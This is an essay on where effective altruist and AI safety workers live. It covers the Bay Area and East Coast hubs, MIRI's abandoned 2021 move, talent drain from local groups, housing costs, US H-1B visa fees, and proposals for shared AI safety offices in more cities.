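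Demand for space in Berkeley was so high in 2022 that the head of one popular workspace reportedly called the city's real estate "the main bottleneck to solving existential risks", a remark repeated in *What equilibrium shifts would you like to see in EA*. Yet the Lightcone office, which opened in August 2021, closed after about a year and a half, as Habryka explained in *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?* The people who used it did not have to leave Berkeley, because the other organisations and most of their friends were still there. Losing an office in a city without those things would have been much harder on them.

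For AI safety, the strongest argument for the Bay Area is that OpenAI and Anthropic are there. Researchers who want to influence these companies, or hire engineers away from them, do better if they can often meet the people who work there. One Californian was about to move to Colorado because he saw no good life for himself in such an expensive place. He still called the case for keeping the main hub in the Bay Area "totally ironclad" for anyone who thinks AI is the most pressing risk, though he also wanted smaller hubs in more cities.

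An effective altruist in Israel objected that much of the best AI research happens outside the Bay Area. Google DeepMind is mostly in London, and Google's and Meta's other researchers are scattered. In one 2022 ranking of universities by AI research, only one of the top twenty (Stanford) was in the Bay Area, against five on the US East Coast and seven in China. A researcher can therefore do good AI work in many places, but the Californian cared about access to the particular companies that build the most advanced systems. His argument is strong for people whose work depends on that access, and much weaker for a biosecurity researcher or for someone who studies AI theory alone and publishes online.

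### Current advice on where to live

80,000 Hours names several major hubs for effective altruists, according to Brobin (2025) in *Are there any EA hubs that are both warm and sunny?*: the Bay Area; London, Oxford and Cambridge in England; Washington DC, especially for US policy; and Boston with its neighbour Cambridge, Massachusetts. Brobin had loved living in Phoenix, where summer temperatures regularly reach 43°C, and wanted to know whether any city with many effective altruists had similar weather. A list of hubs can't answer that kind of question, because it ranks cities by what they offer to a career.

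Rent is the usual reason for ignoring such lists. *Most EAs should probably not be living in high cost-of-living (HCOL) areas* is by someone who bought a one-bedroom flat in Sheffield for £70,000, within walking distance of a station about two hours from London by train. The writer loves London and probably likes it about 50 per cent more than Sheffield, but doesn't think the difference is worth the price. The writer makes an exception for people who gain a great deal from hearing rumours in a local community slightly sooner, such as some people in AI safety. That exception covers a fair share of the people this debate is about.

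### The proposal to move to the East Coast

In September 2022 Kaleem Ahmid, who had worked as a community builder in Boston and helped to organise an effective altruism conference there, made the fullest proposal to replace the Bay Area as the default hub. He urged American effective altruists to centre their community on the coast from Boston to Washington instead, and was about 70 per cent sure of his view. He accepted that people and organisations already in the Bay Area, especially those in AI safety, might do best to stay, and aimed the proposal at new organisations, programmes and events.

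His main reason was that effective altruists recruit heavily at prestigious universities, and he counted ten on the East Coast among the world's top hundred, against two in the Bay Area. His next reason was that the movement's other causes already had centres in the East, with biosecurity in Boston and Baltimore, policy in Washington and animal welfare in New York. Travel would also be easier, since a direct flight to London took about 8 hours from New York and 11 from San Francisco, and the eastern cities were an hour or two apart by air. He expected the move to save money on rent, taxes and taxis, and thought the movement would look less like the pet project of Silicon Valley billionaires if it were less visibly based there.

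A Washington resident who agreed with the conclusion thought most of these reasons were bad. The resident argued that organisers who recruit students can live near the students, while everyone else can live where the jobs are, and that most people don't fly often enough for flight times to matter. If the cost of living were so important, in the resident's view, effective altruists should move to the countryside, where they would save far more than by choosing between San Francisco, Washington and New York. The director of the New York group defended Ahmid on the first point, arguing that students need mentors and future employers nearby, and that an established professional community can supply them. Critics of the argument about reputation doubted that a move would silence anyone, and noted that many people associate Oxford, the movement's other centre, with elitism.

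An effective altruist from Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the more basic objection that Ahmid was comparing the Bay Area with several cities at once. Boston, New York and Washington are much farther apart than Oxford and London. The critic suggested that any two people in a hub should be able to meet easily every week, which isn't possible across the East Coast as a whole. By 2024 New York and Washington together had more EA Survey respondents than the Bay Area, but people in different eastern cities don't have the weekly contact that Claire's case for Berkeley depends on.

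The same critic granted that it might have been better if the movement had started on the East Coast, or somewhere cheap and temperate such as Barcelona. But moving was difficult because the Bay Area had become a *Schelling point*, a choice that people converge on because each expects the others to choose it. Student organisers spent the summer of 2022 in Berkeley largely because other student organisers would be there. Only a few large funders and organisations could have changed that expectation by moving, and the critic guessed that a move would take each of them weeks or months of its entire staff's time.

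### Why everyone can stay in the worse city

Game theory explains how a group can stay in a city that every member would like to leave. Suppose ten organisations work in city A. Each values A at 5 points and city B, which is cheaper and more pleasant, at 8. Each also gains 1 point for every other organisation in its city. With all ten in A, each gets 5 + 9 = 14 points. If all ten were in B, each would get 8 + 9 = 17. But an organisation that moved to B alone would get only 8.

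The table shows the choice facing the next organisation after some of the others have moved. The last column also shows what every organisation in B gets once the newcomer arrives.

| Already in B | Next organisation gets, if it stays in A | Next organisation gets, if it moves to B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 8 |
| 1 | 13 | 9 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 |
| 3 | 11 | 11 |
| 4 | 10 | 12 |
| 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 9 | 5 | 17 |

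No organisation wants to be among the first three to move, and the fourth would do equally well in either city. Once four have moved, each remaining organisation does better by following than by staying. But the first four have dropped from 14 points to 11. They get back to 14 only when the seventh organisation arrives in B, and they come out ahead only when the eighth does. The fifth organisation also scores less when it moves than it did at the start, 12 points instead of 14, but it moves because it would score even less by staying.

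A move that stops halfway is the worst outcome. The ten organisations together have 140 points if all are in A and 170 if all are in B, but only 104 if four are in B and six are in A. Claire fears this kind of split when she worries that the community would fall apart during a move.

If four organisations could trust each other to move together, the rest would have reason to follow. But each of the four has to believe that the other three will go. The same problem arises in a stag hunt, where a group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them hold their positions, while any one of them can leave to catch a rabbit alone. The essay *The Schelling choice is Rabbit, not Stag* argues that people should not expect others to choose the stag by default. Somebody has to make a special effort to persuade everyone that the project is worthwhile and that the others are committed to it.

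Large organisations could make it easier to move a hub. If one organisation's presence is worth more than five ordinary neighbours, its move to B is enough to make the others want to follow one by one. That is roughly why the critic from Cambridge thought any shift would need a major funder. *Where would we set up the next EA hubs*, from March 2022, took the sudden arrival of many effective altruists in the Bahamas as a sign that people will move if the outcome justifies it.

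Moving is also harder in reality than in the game. If moving itself takes more than 3 points from each organisation, even a perfectly coordinated move isn't worth making. Some organisations cannot leave at all. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that research groups at the University of California, Berkeley, are tied to the university. If three of the ten have to stay in A, the seven that move end up with 14 points each, the same as before, and the three left behind drop to 7. In the game, everyone also agrees on B. In 2020 people disagreed about where to go, and someone who would gladly have moved to Boston had no reason to help organise a move to Berlin.

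The game makes moving look too hard in one respect, because it gives the ninth neighbour the same value as the first. By Moretti's main estimate, dividing a cluster in half reduces its output by only about 5 per cent, whereas the worst split in the game reduces the total by a quarter. If his figure is nearer the truth, a second city of moderate size is a much safer experiment than it appears in the table.

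Several people in the 2020 discussion wanted to try that. One argued that a second hub needs only enough people to sustain itself, whereas moving the main hub needs nearly everyone. The new city could suit people Berkeley served badly, such as those who wanted cheaper housing. Another was hopeful only about moves that would make sense even if nobody followed, such as buying a house in a small town within commuting distance of Berkeley, where friends could later buy houses next door. In the terms of the game, such a person gets a better city without giving up the neighbours.

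### MIRI's search for a new home

In late 2020, MIRI was seriously considering moving to the Toronto area or rural New Hampshire. Claire, writing in a personal capacity, thought it was underrating the downside of moving alone. She and her housemates went through every rationalist they knew and could think of only five who might follow MIRI to New Hampshire. She preferred the Boston area if the community had to leave California, and Oxford if it had to leave the United States. Newcomers to either place could find jobs outside the community, an advantage she called "ease of following".

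By May 2021 MIRI had changed its list of possible places but still planned to move. "MIRI is moving (with high probability)!" it announced in *MIRI location optimization (and related topics) discussion*, and it expected to choose a site within about six weeks. It wanted to move mainly to find a place where its researchers could think unusually clearly. It was looking for a quiet campus close to nature, of at least 20 acres and preferably more than 50, with a pleasant town within driving distance. The staff did not want neighbours who would make them feel that trying to save the world was silly. They also wanted a place with little risk of political violence, where no government seemed likely to turn against technology.

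After hundreds of hours of searching, MIRI had narrowed its options to 30 parts of the United States and found two promising campuses. One was near Bellingham, Washington, a town of 90,000 between Seattle and Vancouver. Bellingham had forest trails, direct flights to Oakland several times a week, and homes at about 40 per cent of Berkeley's price per square foot, but few jobs outside the service industry. The other was near Peekskill, a town of 24,000 on the Hudson River, 65 to 75 minutes by train from New York City. MIRI imagined a chain of rationalist communities along the railway line, from very rural to very urban. The drawback there was Lyme disease.

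MIRI estimated about a 50 per cent chance that it would move to one of these areas or somewhere similar. Otherwise it expected to give up on a campus and take offices in a relaxed city such as Reno, Nevada. The estimate did not include staying in Berkeley.

An employee of Open Philanthropy, speaking personally, feared that both places were too far from a major city for MIRI to hire good people, which was arguably what it most needed. Candidates with working partners would be the hardest to attract, because couples need two jobs, which are easiest to find in a large metropolitan area. Someone answered that staff could live in New York and commute to Peekskill against the rush hour on nearly empty trains. People who had lived outside the city replied that an hour to Grand Central usually means an hour and a half or two hours to the final destination. Another reader worried that an institute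 in the woods would suit one particular plan, and that MIRI would be stuck with it if circumstances changed.

On 28 June 2021 Blake Borgeson, the MIRI board member who had led the search, announced that MIRI would stay in the Bay Area unless a new reason to move came up. He said the decision mainly reflected uncertainty about strategy. MIRI had changed its plans in 2020 and was less sure what it would look like in two or five years, so it did not want to pay a large upfront cost for a site that might not suit it. The two favourite sites had also come to look worse. Bellingham seemed increasingly isolated and had dark winters, and the area around Peekskill had some of the highest rates of Lyme disease in the country. For the next year MIRI would try relying less on its Berkeley office, and it expected some staff to live elsewhere.

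In a reply to Ahmid the following year, one effective altruist wrote that MIRI had "quietly" abandoned the move because the established community was too important. Borgeson had in fact announced the decision publicly and did not give that reason, though he did worry that MIRI would be isolated in Bellingham. The community may have influenced the staff more than he said, but the record suggests that MIRI was prepared to leave most of its neighbours behind and stopped when it could no longer predict its own needs. An organisation that would rather be elsewhere can therefore stay in a hub even without a strong pull from its neighbours, because moving is a large burden all at once and staying lets it put off the decision.

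## How hubs draw talent away from local groups

People who move to a hub usually leave a local group behind, and they are often the members it most needs. City and university groups introduce newcomers to effective altruism or AI safety through dinners, talks and reading courses. A few become keen enough to run the events themselves, and they learn to manage volunteers, find speakers and deal with funders. Employers in the hubs want people with those skills and hire the organisers, so the group has to find new ones or shrink. *Talent drain* is this loss of a group's most active members to a hub.

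### The argument over Berkeley

Rationalists began arguing about talent drain in 2017, after a post on another subject, *The Craft is Not The Community* (Constantin, 2017). Constantin described the Berkeley rationalists as a haven for people who didn't fit in elsewhere. She lived on the same street as her friends and hoped they would raise children together. But she thought the community was bad at projects aimed at the outside world, and suggested that members pursue those elsewhere, by the outside world's rules.

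Zvi Mowshowitz, a rationalist in New York, thought Constantin had described a disaster. In *What is Rationalist Berkley's Community Culture* (2017) he complained that many of the best rationalists were moving to Berkeley, "hollowing out and devastating their local communities". He thought they felt comfortable leaving because they believed those communities existed to supply the "real" one. He also complained that, if Constantin was right, they then settled into a culture of living well and forgot about saving the world. This second complaint matters as much as the first, because a group's loss is easier to justify if the hub puts its people to good use. But Raymond Arnold, who was driving across the country to join the Berkeley community, felt a buzz whenever he visited that made saving the world seem a normal thing to attempt.

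In the comments, Mowshowitz added that most of the leading rationalists who had started in New York now lived in Berkeley. The New York group had collapsed for years after they left. Two more vital members had just moved to Berkeley, and the group nearly lost its only space as a result.

A community organiser in Vancouver published a collection of similar stories in 2018 as *The Berkeley Community & The Rest Of Us*. Melbourne had become the strongest rationalist community outside the Bay Area when a whole generation of its members left at the same time to work on threats to human survival. Helen Toner, an Australian AI policy researcher, told the organiser she was uneasy about it. Melbourne recovered, and the organiser thought it had been lucky.

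Seattle's group lost at least half a dozen members, including organisers, in under two years. The Vancouver organiser wrote that Seattle's reading group had stopped meeting regularly for over a year. The person who started the reading group in 2015 disagreed, saying they had handed it over when they left Seattle in late 2016 and that, as far as they knew, it had met ever since. Most of these stories come from people who had lost friends or were describing a city they didn't live in, so some details may be unreliable.

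Vancouver's group lost few people, because Canadians found it hard to get permanent residence in the United States, but it still suffered. Members came back from CFAR's workshops in the Bay Area convinced that only Berkeley could offer what they had felt there, and they stopped trying to build it at home. A commenter replied that people in Berkeley had the same slump after workshops, and that the thriving community the Canadians envied didn't exist outside the workshops. A hub can apparently weaken a distant group without hiring anyone from it, if members come to believe that nothing they do at home counts.

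The prospect of losing people can also stop organisers from starting. Mowshowitz wrote that he wasn't working to build up New York because he didn't know how to stop Berkeley from raiding it. Another New Yorker thought this was too gloomy. Since attending a CFAR event that March, the New Yorker had helped the group meet several new people and find a second venue, and argued that such work brings benefits by the following Tuesday, even if friends later move away. The New Yorker's wife and several close friends had moved the other way, from the Bay Area to New York.

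Some commenters questioned whether there was much of a problem. One argued that "raiding" was the wrong word for people who chose to move, and that a technical AI researcher in Japan could probably do more good by joining an existing group elsewhere than by founding one there. The commenter also pointed out that surveys showed plenty of medium-sized effective altruist hubs. The reply was that surveys count a casual member and a full-time worker equally, so the loss of a few key people might not show up. The 2019 EA Survey later gave this reply some support, as its most engaged respondents were more concentrated in the Bay Area than the rest.

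The Vancouver organiser's greatest fear was that enough local groups would collapse at the same time for Berkeley to start shrinking too. Berkeley seemed to be taking leaders faster than local groups could train new ones, and it had largely relied on other cities to replace the members it lost. In the comments, the organiser soon called such a collapse quite unlikely, partly because visa rules and cheaper universities kept many rationalists in their own countries until their late twenties.

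Four years later, in a follow-up called *Changes in Community Dynamics* (2022), the organiser had changed their mind about much of the first post. AI alignment now seemed more urgent and AI development was concentrated in the Bay Area, so they thought spreading the community out had too many downsides. Effective altruism, which recruited worldwide, had also become the main source of people moving there. But the organiser still feared that if too many groups lost their leaders at once, "the entire talent pipeline may collapse." The Centre for Effective Altruism was even advertising the route to the hubs, telling prospective organisers on its Community Building Grants page that many former grantees had gone on to other organisations in the movement.

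A commenter from Philadelphia had once urged people to stay out of the Bay Area for the sake of other cities, but was becoming less sure that talent drain did much harm. The few ambitious people in Philadelphia didn't seem to do much for the other members, some of whom didn't want to attempt anything.

### A hypothetical group

The effect on a local group depends on who leaves. Suppose a group has 30 members, 4 of them organisers. Each year 6 people join, 3 leave because they lose interest or move away for other reasons, and 2 leave for a hub, so the group grows by 1. If the 2 who leave for the hub are half of the organisers, and recruitment halves as a result, the group gains 3, loses 5 and shrinks by 2 a year.

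The table also shows the size at which each version of the group would settle if the numbers of recruits and hub departures stayed the same and ordinary turnover remained a tenth of the membership. That size is ten times the difference between recruits and hub departures.

| Hypothetical case | Recruits a year | Ordinary losses in first year | Losses to the hub a year | Change in first year | Eventual size |
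|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody goes to a hub | 6 | 3 | 0 | +3 | 60 |
| Two go, and recruitment holds up | 6 | 3 | 2 | +1 | 40 |
| Two go, and recruitment halves | 3 | 3 | 2 | −2 | 10 |

The hub takes the same number of people in the last two cases, so the whole difference between them comes from the three recruits a year who never join. In the last case, the hub is unlikely to keep getting two people a year, because it would have to hire two of every three recruits.

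The example assumes that recruitment depends on a few organisers, and people who run and fund groups agree. The Centre for Effective Altruism, in *Transitioning the Community Building Grants program* (2026), called a group's impact "strongly contingent on the quality of its leadership." 80,000 Hours, in *AI safety fieldbuilding*, warns that university groups can easily fall apart without strong organisers. Many groups also have few highly engaged members, meaning people who have spent at least 100 hours on effective altruism and taken some significant action because of it. The Centre's census, *Growth and engagement in EA groups* (2023), found a median of six per group, so a group of that size would lose a third of them if two left.

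The example's rate of loss is probably high for an average group. According to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the AI safety field gained about 700 full-time workers worldwide between 2022 and 2025, or about 230 a year. The Centre knew of 362 active effective altruism groups in January 2023. Even if every additional worker had come from one of these groups, each group would have lost fewer than one person a year on average. This estimate leaves out people who replaced departing staff and people who took jobs in other causes. Some groups may also have lost far more than the average, since a small share of them produced most of the highly engaged members.

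### When a departure is a success

Members of the effective altruism group in Edinburgh used to feel that Oxford was "taking" their best people. *Small EA Groups and Invisible Impact*, by someone who had shared that feeling, argues that the feeling is mostly tribal. A member who leaves for a hub may do the most useful work of anyone the group ever recruited, but the group doesn't see it, while it hears every month about the exciting projects of the members who stay. The author suggested keeping in touch with people who leave and inviting them back to give talks.

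An organiser in Hungary mostly agreed, reasoning that if most of a group's impact comes from a few very engaged people, helping them do slightly better work is worth more than protecting the group. At a time when Australia had no AI safety organisations, the organiser of an AI safety group in Brisbane expected committed members to leave for London or the Bay Area, and was considering handovers like those that student groups arrange before graduation. Another commenter, whose college friends had answered questions and drawn them into the movement, thought the sadness was more than tribalism because newcomers in a small city would probably have no one to do that for them.

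Ryan Kidd is a good example of an organiser who contributed more by leaving his local group than he could have by staying. He helped to run the effective altruism group at the University of Queensland during his physics PhD, took part in the pilot of MATS, and sent one of its organisers a document on how to improve the programme. Since late 2022 he has co-led MATS, which is now one of the main training programmes in AI safety.

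The Edinburgh argument is about a single departure, while the Vancouver organiser was worried about the rate of departures, so both can be right. Which one applies depends mainly on how quickly the group finds a successor. In the hypothetical group, four organisers bring in six recruits a year, or 1.5 each, and one recruit in three ends up at the hub. An organiser who moves there adds one worker at once, but the hub loses half a future worker for every year the post stays empty. If a successor takes over within two years, the hub ends up with more people. If nobody ever does, it eventually has fewer than if the organiser had stayed. This calculation is biased towards moving because it treats all workers as equally good and gives no value to members who stay in their own city.

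The group has less time to find a successor if the organiser could do the same job from home while running the group. By Moretti's formula, a person who moves from a cluster of 5 people to one of 500 produces about 37 per cent more, assuming the effect is causal. The hub gains only about a quarter of a worker, because it would have had the rest of the organiser's work anyway, so the group has to find a successor within about six months for the hub's gain to outweigh the group's loss. The time would be shorter still if Mowshowitz is right that Berkeley's culture leads some people to stop doing useful work after they arrive, since they add little to the hub.

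### Where hub staff come from

Testing the warning about a collapsing pipeline would require data on where hub staff first got involved and what happened to local groups after their organisers left. No one seems to have published either in full.

The best evidence on the first point is a 2023 Coefficient Giving survey, which Asya Bergal described in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). Her team funds much of the training and recruitment in AI safety, including university groups. The survey asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four most important influences on their careers. A quarter named a university group, compared with 20 per cent for 80,000 Hours and 12 per cent for the movement's main conferences.

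If groups had that much influence, the closure of many of them would hurt the hubs. But the survey doesn't show which groups mattered. Of the people whose careers Bergal describes, two had been in the AI safety group at Harvard and one in the effective altruism group at Oxford. Both groups may be able to lose a few organisers to a nearby employer without much damage. If most hub staff came from places like those, many groups in smaller cities could close before the hubs were affected. The survey also measured what influenced people rather than where they first joined, and the funder ran it partly to evaluate its own grants.

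Some students leave for a hub before they graduate. One Harvard student met a researcher at a retreat, joined MATS, and took time off from his degree to work at Redwood Research in Berkeley. The Harvard group would have lost him at graduation anyway, so it lost only his remaining time as a student, whereas a city group can lose a member who might have stayed for decades.

### What happened to the groups

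The number of active effective altruism groups known to the Centre rose from 233 in late 2020 to 362 in January 2023, while money for community building was plentiful. Twenty-eight groups in the census described themselves as inactive, and half of those were new groups that hadn't become active yet. So the warning of a general collapse didn't come true in those years. But the census had no question about why groups had stopped, and people whose group has closed are less likely to respond. Much of the growth came from universities, where the number of groups roughly doubled, so it is weaker evidence about the city communities that had complained of losing people.

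Engagement with the Centre for Effective Altruism's programmes fell moderately in 2023 and 2024, then rose by 20 to 25 per cent in 2025. According to the Centre, the university groups in its pilot programme had 84 highly engaged members in 2025, up from 36 the year before. It also reported in *Building sustainable momentum* that it had revived several lapsed university groups, including Stanford's. Stanford is in the Bay Area, so its group can't have lapsed because members had to move to a distant hub, though nearby employers may have hired its organisers.

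Some groups are at risk for reasons unrelated to hubs. In *The reality of long-term EA community building*, the two organisers of EA Barcelona describe how the group became an informal centre for effective altruism in Spain on less than 1.2 full-time salaries. Their grant ended in December 2025, when the funder unexpectedly declined to renew it. If the organisers then moved away to find work, someone who counted closures without checking their causes might blame the hubs.

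### Which groups last

In October 2020, while Claire was comparing cities, other rationalists discussed on LessWrong whether the community should have one hub or many. One of them pointed out that the people best at running meetups usually also want jobs close to the community, and they move to where those jobs are. The commenter listed four conditions, any of which could keep a community going outside the Bay Area: good organisers who don't want such jobs, enough members to replace the ones who leave, suitable local jobs, or remote jobs with Bay Area organisations.

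The first condition depends partly on luck, though the Hungarian organiser expected plenty of people to stay for personal reasons. The second is hard for a new group to meet, since it needs many members before it can withstand losing any. A city can try to create local jobs, and the Hungarian organiser thought that organisations in cheaper countries could be worth funding even if they mainly prepared people for jobs abroad. Only employers in the hubs can offer remote work. Funders can also pay organisers to stay, an option missing from the list.

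The student group at Georgia Tech in Atlanta met the second condition. The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative (2026) reported that more than 15 members had won paid fellowships or full-time jobs in the 2025–26 academic year, though not all of them will have left Atlanta, since some of the programmes are remote. One former organiser is now chief of staff at METR, a Berkeley organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The group still grew to between 50 and 100 active members, because it had accepted more than 150 people into its introductory courses. It also has successors ready, because it pairs each new organiser with an experienced one and gives candidates a two-week trial.

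Most universities have no AI safety group for hubs to draw people from. In *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, Chin and Rodskog (2026) count groups at only 37 of the top 100 American universities. A group usually starts only when a student has already learned about AI safety elsewhere, knows that support exists and is willing to do the work. Chin and Rodskog have begun to look for such students, with funding from Kairos, an organisation that supports student groups.

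Hubs can help start local groups as well as draw people away from them. Lucy and Josh, two students at the University of British Columbia, recount in *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* that organisers at a Bay Area workshop in May 2024 convinced them they could start an AI safety group. They had found no visible AI safety community on their campus or elsewhere in Vancouver, six years after the Vancouver organiser had described the city's rationalists as flourishing. Both founders were in their final year, so they would soon need successors whether or not a hub hired them.

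## People who cannot move to a hub

Hubs draw away the members of local groups who are free to move. Other members want the same jobs but can't take them, because many AI safety employers require their staff to live near the office or strongly prefer it. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs*, which proposes shared offices in more cities, is mainly about these people and warns that the field may be losing many of them in mid-career. A new graduate can move to Berkeley fairly easily, but a forty-year-old engineer may have a partner with a job, children at school and parents nearby.

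### Rent, and whether to pay it

*Most EAs should probably not be living in high cost-of-living (HCOL) areas*, written by the buyer of the £70,000 flat in Sheffield, estimates that housing in London costs three to six times as much, depending on how much inconvenience a person will accept. At that ratio, a similar flat in London would cost £210,000 to £420,000, before the extra interest on a larger mortgage.

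A single person can live in a hub for less than these prices suggest. One European working in San Francisco for a few months estimated that it cost about $1,100 a month more than living in a place in Europe outside the hubs, and more than half of that was membership of a shared office. The European slept in a very cheap shared flat and lived on beans, protein powder and leftovers from the office, which few parents could do. The European thought the advice to avoid hubs mattered most for people who want to start a family or settle down, since they may commit to much larger costs.

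The Sheffield writer argues that living somewhere cheaper leaves people with spare money to start organisations that might fail, spend longer looking for the right job, retrain, or look after their health. The writer lived in Oxford for several years and thinks most people overestimate what a hub gives them after the first one to three months. Many of the writer's friends in hubs work from home most days, go to two or fewer effective altruism events a month, and barely talk to anyone when they use a shared office. The writer recommends living somewhere cheaper and visiting the hubs for conferences, or when changing jobs or raising money. The exceptions include people early in their careers, people whose team already works in one place, and people who lose motivation away from other EAs.

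Some readers thought the writer had overlooked the larger benefits of living in a hub. One pointed out that people can't save more than they spend, whereas the right city might multiply their earnings or impact by ten. This reader recommended San Francisco for AI, Berkeley or London for AI safety, Washington for governance and New York for finance. The tenfold figure was an illustration, and it far exceeds anything in the research on inventors. Moretti estimates that even a move from a median cluster to the Bay Area raises a computer scientist's output by about 60 per cent. Another reader argued that someone who lives among wealthy people can persuade them to donate far more than the rent, and that ten or twenty events a year is a lot.

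Two readers had tried living far from the hubs. One had moved home to Melbourne after six months in Oxford and four years in London, and suspected that their impact had fallen a lot, even though they attended one or two conferences a year. They blamed both the distance and the time difference, which makes meetings hard to schedule and which few employers will hire across. The other had moved to Paraguay, saved 80 to 90 per cent of their earnings, and used consulting profits to start an organisation called Sentinel before it had any outside funding. They conceded that they might have had more impact in the United States if living there had helped them raise more money from donors.

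The way employers set pay also affects the choice. A reader who had run a financial technology company paid staff more if they came into the office, and thought remote workers in cheap places should accept less. The Sheffield writer replied that employers usually adjust pay by a percentage, which has odd effects. Suppose living in London costs £12,000 a year more than living in Sheffield, and a charity pays its London staff 20 per cent extra. Ignoring tax, a junior employee on £40,000 gets £8,000 more and is £4,000 worse off in London, while a senior one on £100,000 gets £20,000 more and is £8,000 better off. This pushes junior staff out of the hub, although the writer says they gain most from being there.

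The advice to live somewhere cheap works only for people whose employers let them, and one reader doubted that many EAs have such jobs. It also works better in England than in most places because London is unusually easy to reach by train, whereas an engineer in Denver can't visit Berkeley for the day. Some EAs have tried to make cheaper places more sociable by sharing houses and offices there for a few weeks or months. One example, the Impact Hub in Da Nang, Vietnam, had 25 participants, according to *Join the next Impact Hubs in Sofia*.

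### Visas

Some people can't move to a hub, whatever the rent, because they can't get permission to work there. American employers hire many skilled foreigners on the H-1B visa, which lasts three years and can usually be extended once for three more. Congress limits new visas to 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees from American universities (JURIST, 2026, *US appeals court continues ban on $100K fee for H-1B visas*).

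In September 2025 President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for each new H-1B petition. The government later clarified that the fee would not generally apply to students and visitors already in the country, which the American Institute of Physics said removed a major potential barrier to their staying. The fee therefore mainly affected people abroad. A Nigerian who had just finished a degree at Berkeley could usually switch to an H-1B without the fee, but an employer hiring an equally good engineer from Lagos had to pay it.

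Courts have disagreed about the fee. A federal judge in Washington upheld it in December 2025, but on 8 June 2026 a federal court in Massachusetts struck down the policy that put it into effect. Four days later the judge suspended his ruling while the government sought emergency relief, so the fee applied again, according to the immigration law firm Klasko (2026). In July the appeals court in Boston refused that relief because it thought the government was unlikely to win. In September Trump nevertheless extended the order to 21 September 2027 (*Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring*, The New Indian Express, 2026). The Massachusetts ruling still barred the government from collecting the fee while the appeals court reviewed the case, according to *Trump extends push for $100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (Geo News, 2026).

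The government may introduce a similar fee by another route. In August 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (2026), in *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions*, proposed a charge of $103,265 on every petition that counts towards the annual limit, including those for people with advanced American degrees. The Nigerian graduate of Berkeley would no longer avoid the fee. The department took comments until 24 September (Seyfarth, 2026, *DHS Proposes New $103,265 Fee for H-1B Cap Petitions*) and must issue a final rule before it can charge anyone.

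The proposed charge would apply to nonprofits as well as companies, but not to employers that are exempt from the annual limit, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). American law exempts universities and many nonprofit research organisations, so a safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, could avoid the charge, but one at Anthropic could not. The charge comes to about $34,400 a year for each employee over three years, or about $17,200 a year over six. An AI company can afford that. For a charity that had to pay it, sixteen petitions would cost about $1.65 million. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI — General Support (2025)* (2025) records a March 2025 grant of the same size (£1,268,000) to a shared office in London.

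Other changes also favour large, rich employers. Since February 2026 the government has given better-paid workers a higher chance of selection for the limited places, according to Foley & Lardner. This probably hurts junior researchers and the small organisations that hire them. In September the president also ordered closer scrutiny of companies that employ foreign workers, especially those accused of laying off Americans. *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders* (Anderson, 2026) lists this order among several new restrictions on hiring skilled foreigners.

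Some people can instead use the O-1 visa, which is for people of extraordinary ability and has no annual limit. After the 2025 order, a LessWrong user replying in *davekasten's Shortform* guessed that most people reading the thread would qualify. Someone answered that many H-1B holders are engineers, while many of the O-1's requirements suit academics and researchers. AI safety organisations need both engineers and researchers, so the O-1 is only a partial way around the H-1B fee.

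Visas also limit what a shared office can do. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* gives seven examples of cities with many technical workers and no AI safety office: Seattle, Los Angeles, Dallas, Austin, Denver, Atlanta and Montreal. An office in Seattle might let an American engineer stay in the field without moving their family, but a foreigner needs the same permission to work in Seattle as in Berkeley. Of the seven, only Montreal offers a way around American visa rules. In 2022, *Where would we set up the next EA hubs* had already listed the ease of hiring international workers among its criteria for choosing a city.

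### Shared offices in more cities

The proposed office would house new organisations as they grew, independent researchers, academics, students, remote workers and perhaps whole branches of organisations based elsewhere. The city's AI safety group and its university groups could meet there. Someone thinking of changing career could get to know people in the field before giving up a job, and might then find work with one of the organisations in the office. A founder who couldn't move would have colleagues who took the idea seriously. The writer also hopes that having more separate communities would reduce groupthink.

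The writer concedes four objections. The people who could run such an office well could do other valuable work instead. A new office faces the same chicken-and-egg problem that a member of the Lightcone team saw in New York. Offices are expensive, though the writer thinks a lack of money doesn't generally hold AI safety back. An office might also do net harm by keeping people away from the Bay Area, Washington or London, even if it helped others who couldn't move.

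Organisers have tried to get around the chicken-and-egg problem by counting users before signing a lease. In *Interested in working from a new Boston AI Safety Hub?*, Topaz and Covarrubias (2025) asked professionals whether they would work in a proposed office in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They had not committed to renting it, and said the decision would depend partly on how many people were interested. This protects funders from paying for an empty office, but it mostly counts people who already know they want to work on AI safety, and misses people such as mid-career engineers who have never met anyone in the field.

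*AI Safety Hub Free Agency* instead proposes sending experienced founders to cities that have no organisation. Its writer, who founded the AI safety group in Lisbon, says many people can't enter the field because they can't afford to move or lack a passport that would let them live long-term in the United States, Britain or the European Union. On the writer's map, all of Africa has seven AI safety communities, fewer than the Netherlands, and South Korea has none. A visiting founder would spend three to six months in a city setting up an organisation with a local person, who would own it from the start and earn a competitive local salary.

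The plan relies on a few founders who each start several organisations. Its writer expects one founder to start three or four a year, but also thinks that founders should stay about six months in each place, which would allow only two. One reader objected that founding a group takes local knowledge and contacts, and that existing support programmes could give local organisers the same advice if they had more staff. The writer says that locals in Lisbon were already interested and only needed somewhere to go. This suggests that they lacked someone to get things started, but it doesn't show that this person had to come from abroad.

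### New workers and diverted workers

The fourth objection depends on what the people who use an office would have done without it. Some would have stayed out of the field, and their work is a gain. Others would have moved to a larger hub, and if hubs make people more productive, the field loses some of the work they would have done there. Still others would have done the same job from home, and the office helps them only as far as it improves their concentration and gives them company.

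Moretti's formula allows a rough comparison between workers a new city diverts from the main hub and workers it newly brings into the field. Suppose the hub has 500 people and the new city has 50. At Moretti's elasticity of 0.0676, a person in the smaller city produces 10^−0.0676, or 0.856, of what the same person would produce in the hub. The field therefore loses 0.144 of a hub worker's output for each diverted worker and gains 0.856 for each new one, so one new worker makes up for about six diverted ones. Counting the effects on neighbours does not change this ratio, because the formula scales the gain and the loss equally.

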